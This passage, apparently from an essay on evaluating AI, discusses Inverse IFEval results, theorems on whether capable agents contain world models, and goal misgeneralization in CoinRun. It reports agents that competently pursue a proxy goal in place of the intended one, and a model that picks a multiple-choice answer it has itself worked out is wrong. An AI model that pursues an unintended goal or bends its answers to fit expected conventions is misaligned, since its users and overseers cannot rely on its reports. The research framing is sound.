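| Mid-turn modification | Several questions, each cancelled by the next | 85% | 40% |
| Counterfactual answering | A question about a text that credits a Sherlock Holmes novel to H. G. Wells | 82% | 46% |
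| All types | | 76% | 30% |

A model can follow ordinary constraints well and still do poorly on *Inverse IFEval*. A larger Qwen3 model without extended reasoning ranked fifth of 15 on IFEval, which tests ordinary constraints, but last on *Inverse IFEval*. Even the weakest models usually left comments out of code when told to, perhaps because people often ask for that.

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering, improved overall scores. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 54% in English with reasoning and 40% without. Those scores came from separately trained versions, but other models also scored higher when the researchers switched reasoning on than when they switched it off. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider a habit.

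The effect differed greatly between types, though. Reasoning raised the large Qwen3's English score on deliberately incorrect answers from 22% to 58% but lowered its score on question correction from 35% to 6%. The same pattern appeared in Chinese and in the smaller Qwen3. Longer reasoning may make a model more likely to conclude that one of the options must be intended.

Scores have risen since, at least among the weaker models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, from early 2026, reports scores from 69.3% to 80.9% for nine models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.3%. ByteDance helped create the test and three of the nine models are its own, so an independent check would be useful.

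The test has other weaknesses. Its creators don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. They also inferred the conventions from data they had seen, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their data. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model's own training taught it the opposite.

Some failures are debatable too. In question correction, nobody tells the model to reject the options, so choosing the nearest one doesn't break any instruction. In another case, researchers told a model to avoid "bullet point format" and counted its numbered list as a failure. The model had followed the literal instruction, though a user might well have meant to exclude numbered lists.

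### Misunderstanding, habit or inability

A model that fails such a test may have misunderstood the instruction, followed a habit in spite of it, or been unable to produce the required output. Webson and Pavlick considered similar possibilities for the models that did equally well with good and irrelevant prompts. Inability was a poor explanation, since these models had learned to judge fairly accurately whether one sentence follows from another. The models could not simply have ignored the prompts either, because misleading or missing prompts often lowered their scores. Webson and Pavlick therefore doubted that the models understood prompts as people do.

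Habit is a more plausible explanation when the model gives the answer that would normally be right. In one example from *Inverse IFEval*, Doubao-1.6-Thinking was supposed to answer five easy questions and get only one right. It answered all five correctly, including 9 times 3, though it could surely have given wrong answers. But the prompt said that it could "only answer 1 correctly", which it might have read as a prediction about its performance, so we can't rule out misunderstanding.

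Claude Opus 4 gave clearer evidence when it had to find the weight of a cup. It worked out the correct answer, 75 grams, and noted that this wasn't among the options. It still picked an option, as multiple-choice questions normally require, choosing 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

The same model failed in a different way when it had to put three deliberate typos in the last sentence. It put in four. It had evidently understood that it should misspell words, and had overcome the convention of spelling them correctly, but it lost count. When it had to add the letter b to every word, it missed a few. Errors like these suggest limited precision, and many of IFBench's constraints require even more precision. For example, writing three sentences with the same number of characters and no shared words is hard even for someone who understands the request perfectly.

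Repeated attempts can help distinguish inability from habit. *Inverse IFEval* sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best. Four of the five models tested this way scored close to 90% or higher, which the paper takes as a sign that the models are capable of the tasks.

The result suggests that the models can sometimes answer many of the questions correctly, but it doesn't show that they could do so reliably if they tried. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. Grading errors could also inflate the result, because language models graded the answers with 98% accuracy. If they wrongly passed 2% of failed answers at random, a model that never succeeded would still appear to succeed at least once in 32 attempts on almost half of the questions.

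Improvement after training is also ambiguous. Tülu rose from 7% to 48% on rules about words, so a network of its size can follow many of these rules. But the training may have taught it to count and plan its words better, or only to put the constraint ahead of giving an ordinary answer.

An experimenter could separate the three explanations by testing the parts of an instruction. For the typos, the experimenter could first ask the model to judge whether several finished answers meet the requirement, which tests understanding. The model could then be asked to misspell single words and count the misspellings in a given sentence, which tests ability without also requiring a good answer. If the model passed both tests and then wrote three perfectly spelled sentences, habit would be the likely cause. If it instead made four typos when asked for three, the likely cause would be the difficulty of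 writing the answer and keeping track of the typos at the same time.

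## What success and failure on new goals can prove

Testing the parts of an instruction separately can explain one failure at a time. Some researchers have tried to draw a more general conclusion from how well a policy does across a very large set of goals. Informally, the argument is:

1. There are too many goals for the policy to have memorized what to do for each.
2. The policy reaches nearly all of them.
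3. It must therefore use knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this argument in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning an approximation of the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

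### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time. The agent always observes the current state, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, each one now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. "Eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of two. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, of which the agent has to complete only one.

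Even a perfect agent will sometimes fail in a world that involves chance, so the theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. The agent's regret is bounded by δ if its probability of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

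### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that a robot stands at a closed door (the state) and pushes it (the action), and that the door sticks, so it opens only with probability p. An experimenter can find p by giving the robot goals and watching its first move. Each goal offers two alternatives:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

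The robot closes the door after each success. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press. If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The experimenter raises k from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot switches from red to green. The best possible robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 6, because 35% is more than half of 65%, but not at 5, because 15% is less than half of 85%. By the same reasoning, it must switch by 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and result yields the whole model.

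Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, because the button counts as one sub-goal and each try as two. For a goal depth of n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ at 0.5, the error for this door is at most about 0.20 after ten tries and 0.065 after a hundred. Even a mediocre agent therefore reveals an accurate model if it stays equally competent on much longer goals. Rare events are an exception, because over ten tries an optimal robot would treat a door that opens once in a hundred pushes exactly like one that never opens.

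Single-step goals reveal much less. Suppose a robot can push or pull a door, and its goal is for the door to be open after the next action. It only needs to know which action is more likely to work. Pushing is the best choice whether pushing and pulling work 99% and 98% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices on such goals put no limits on any individual probability. The choices can show only that one action is at least as good as another. The longer goals reveal more because the robot has to compare different numbers of successes of the same action.

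### A table with all the answers

The theorem doesn't rule out memorization. In the door example, the robot could store a list of eleven entries, with "red" for k from 0 to 6 and "green" for 7 to 10. It would press the right button every time without calculating anything, and the experimenter could still infer 0.7 from its choices. By the theorem's definition, this list contains a world model because the information is in it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains the model, not that it uses the model to plan, so their conclusion is weaker than that of the informal argument.

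The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that behaviour can't show whether a system is intelligent. Against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, he described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of limited length. At each turn, it looks up a conversation that begins like the current one and outputs the next line. Block held that the machine has no intelligence, even though its replies are sensible. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

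If a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, such a table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block's argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, so the table's size doesn't refute it. But as the LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out, real policies have limited memory, which rules out a complete table in practice.

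The theorem's full set of goals is also too large to store in a table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of goals with two alternatives grows as 2^(2n|S||A|), where n is the depth of the goals, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. A world with 20 states and five actions has about 10⁶⁰⁰ such goals at depth ten.

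But the proof uses only a small fraction of the possible goals, about one for each value of k for each combination of state, action and result. The same small world has 2,000 such combinations. With 50 tries each, the first moves would fill a table of about 100,000 entries, which a computer can easily store. An agent could therefore memorize the goals that the proof needs, even though the full set is too large to memorize. The theorem also applies to practised and new goals alike, so a tester who wants to rule out memorization has to check the training data separately.

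In practice, the more serious alternative is a small table whose entries the policy can adapt to many similar goals, like the instruction-keyed lookup in the robot tests. Testing many goals then matters less than testing goals that require different actions. A comment on the LessWrong post *clarifying the agent like structure problem* makes a similar point about nuclear bombs, which reliably produce one end state by doing the same thing everywhere.

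### How close real tests come

Benchmarks for robots and game agents fall far short of the theorem's conditions. They have dozens or hundreds of tasks, and rarely make an agent choose between two long sequences based on how likely each is. In the theorem's terms, "reach this destination" is a goal of depth one, for which the error bound is useless. The theorem is therefore consistent with the results of the taxi-route predictor, which found valid routes to nearly all new destinations but failed after detours.

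The regret bound also has to hold for the worst goal. If the policy never achieves one of the goals used in the proof, but a better policy could, then δ is 1 and the theorem no longer limits the error. Lawson and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to make a policy's representations reflect how its environment works, but the plain imitation policies they tested failed in most trials with new combinations of start and goal.

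The method may work under weaker conditions. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but as the training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals of depth 50. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment couldn't show that an agent without an explicit model learns an implicit one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives better evidence on that question. It recovers the dynamics from the action values of goal-conditioned agents that have no explicit model, even when the set of goals falls well short of what its theory requires.

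Other work relaxes the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case bound with an average over a chosen family of goals. Cifuentes allows agents to choose at random if δ is below one half. At δ = ½, the robot could choose between the buttons by coin toss for every k and reveal nothing. He also allows the agent to observe the world only partly, but the goals must still concern the world's real state. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

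All these results concern a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when the robot presses a switch. To plan for any goal, the robot needs only the probability that both come on. If someone disconnects the buzzer, it also needs to know whether the buzzer was triggering the lamp.

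### Knowing the world and having a goal

Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that the world model can be inferred from a policy and its goals. Because the experimenter supplies those goals, the result can show that the agent has learned about its environment, but not that it has a goal of its own.

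Low regret across all values of k shows that the command affects the agent's behaviour. A robot that ignored k and always pressed green would almost never succeed when k is 0, even though pressing red would almost always succeed.

### What a failure leaves open

A policy's failure to produce the outcome it was told to produce does not prove that it wasn't pursuing that outcome. As the robot and grid tests showed, the policy may lack the skill or have a false picture of the world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves more generally that if an agent falls far enough short of the best possible performance on every goal in a set, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal.

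A policy can also fail by competently pursuing a different outcome. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They rewarded agents for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles to avoid. The player started on the left, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and travelled skilfully to the right-hand end.

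In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was hardly any evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent kept moving right after passing the coin. The small difference in success rates may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

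More varied training made the agents pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the cheese's location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

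These agents received no command, so only the reward specified the intended goal, and the reward may fit several goals. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the trainer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

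Attributing a different goal to an agent also requires evidence. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of its behaviour: that it is optimizing some reward, or that it is a "device" running a fixed program. The result depends partly on how likely we considered each explanation beforehand. Suppose an agent runs to the right, which has probability 0.5 if its goal is to reach the end and probability 1 if it follows the program "go right and jump over obstacles". If we considered the goal ten times as likely as the program before seeing the run, it is still five times as likely afterwards. If we considered them equally likely, the program is now twice as likely as the goal.

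Counterfactual changes provide better evidence here too. Each CoinRun level has different obstacles, and the agent still reached the end.
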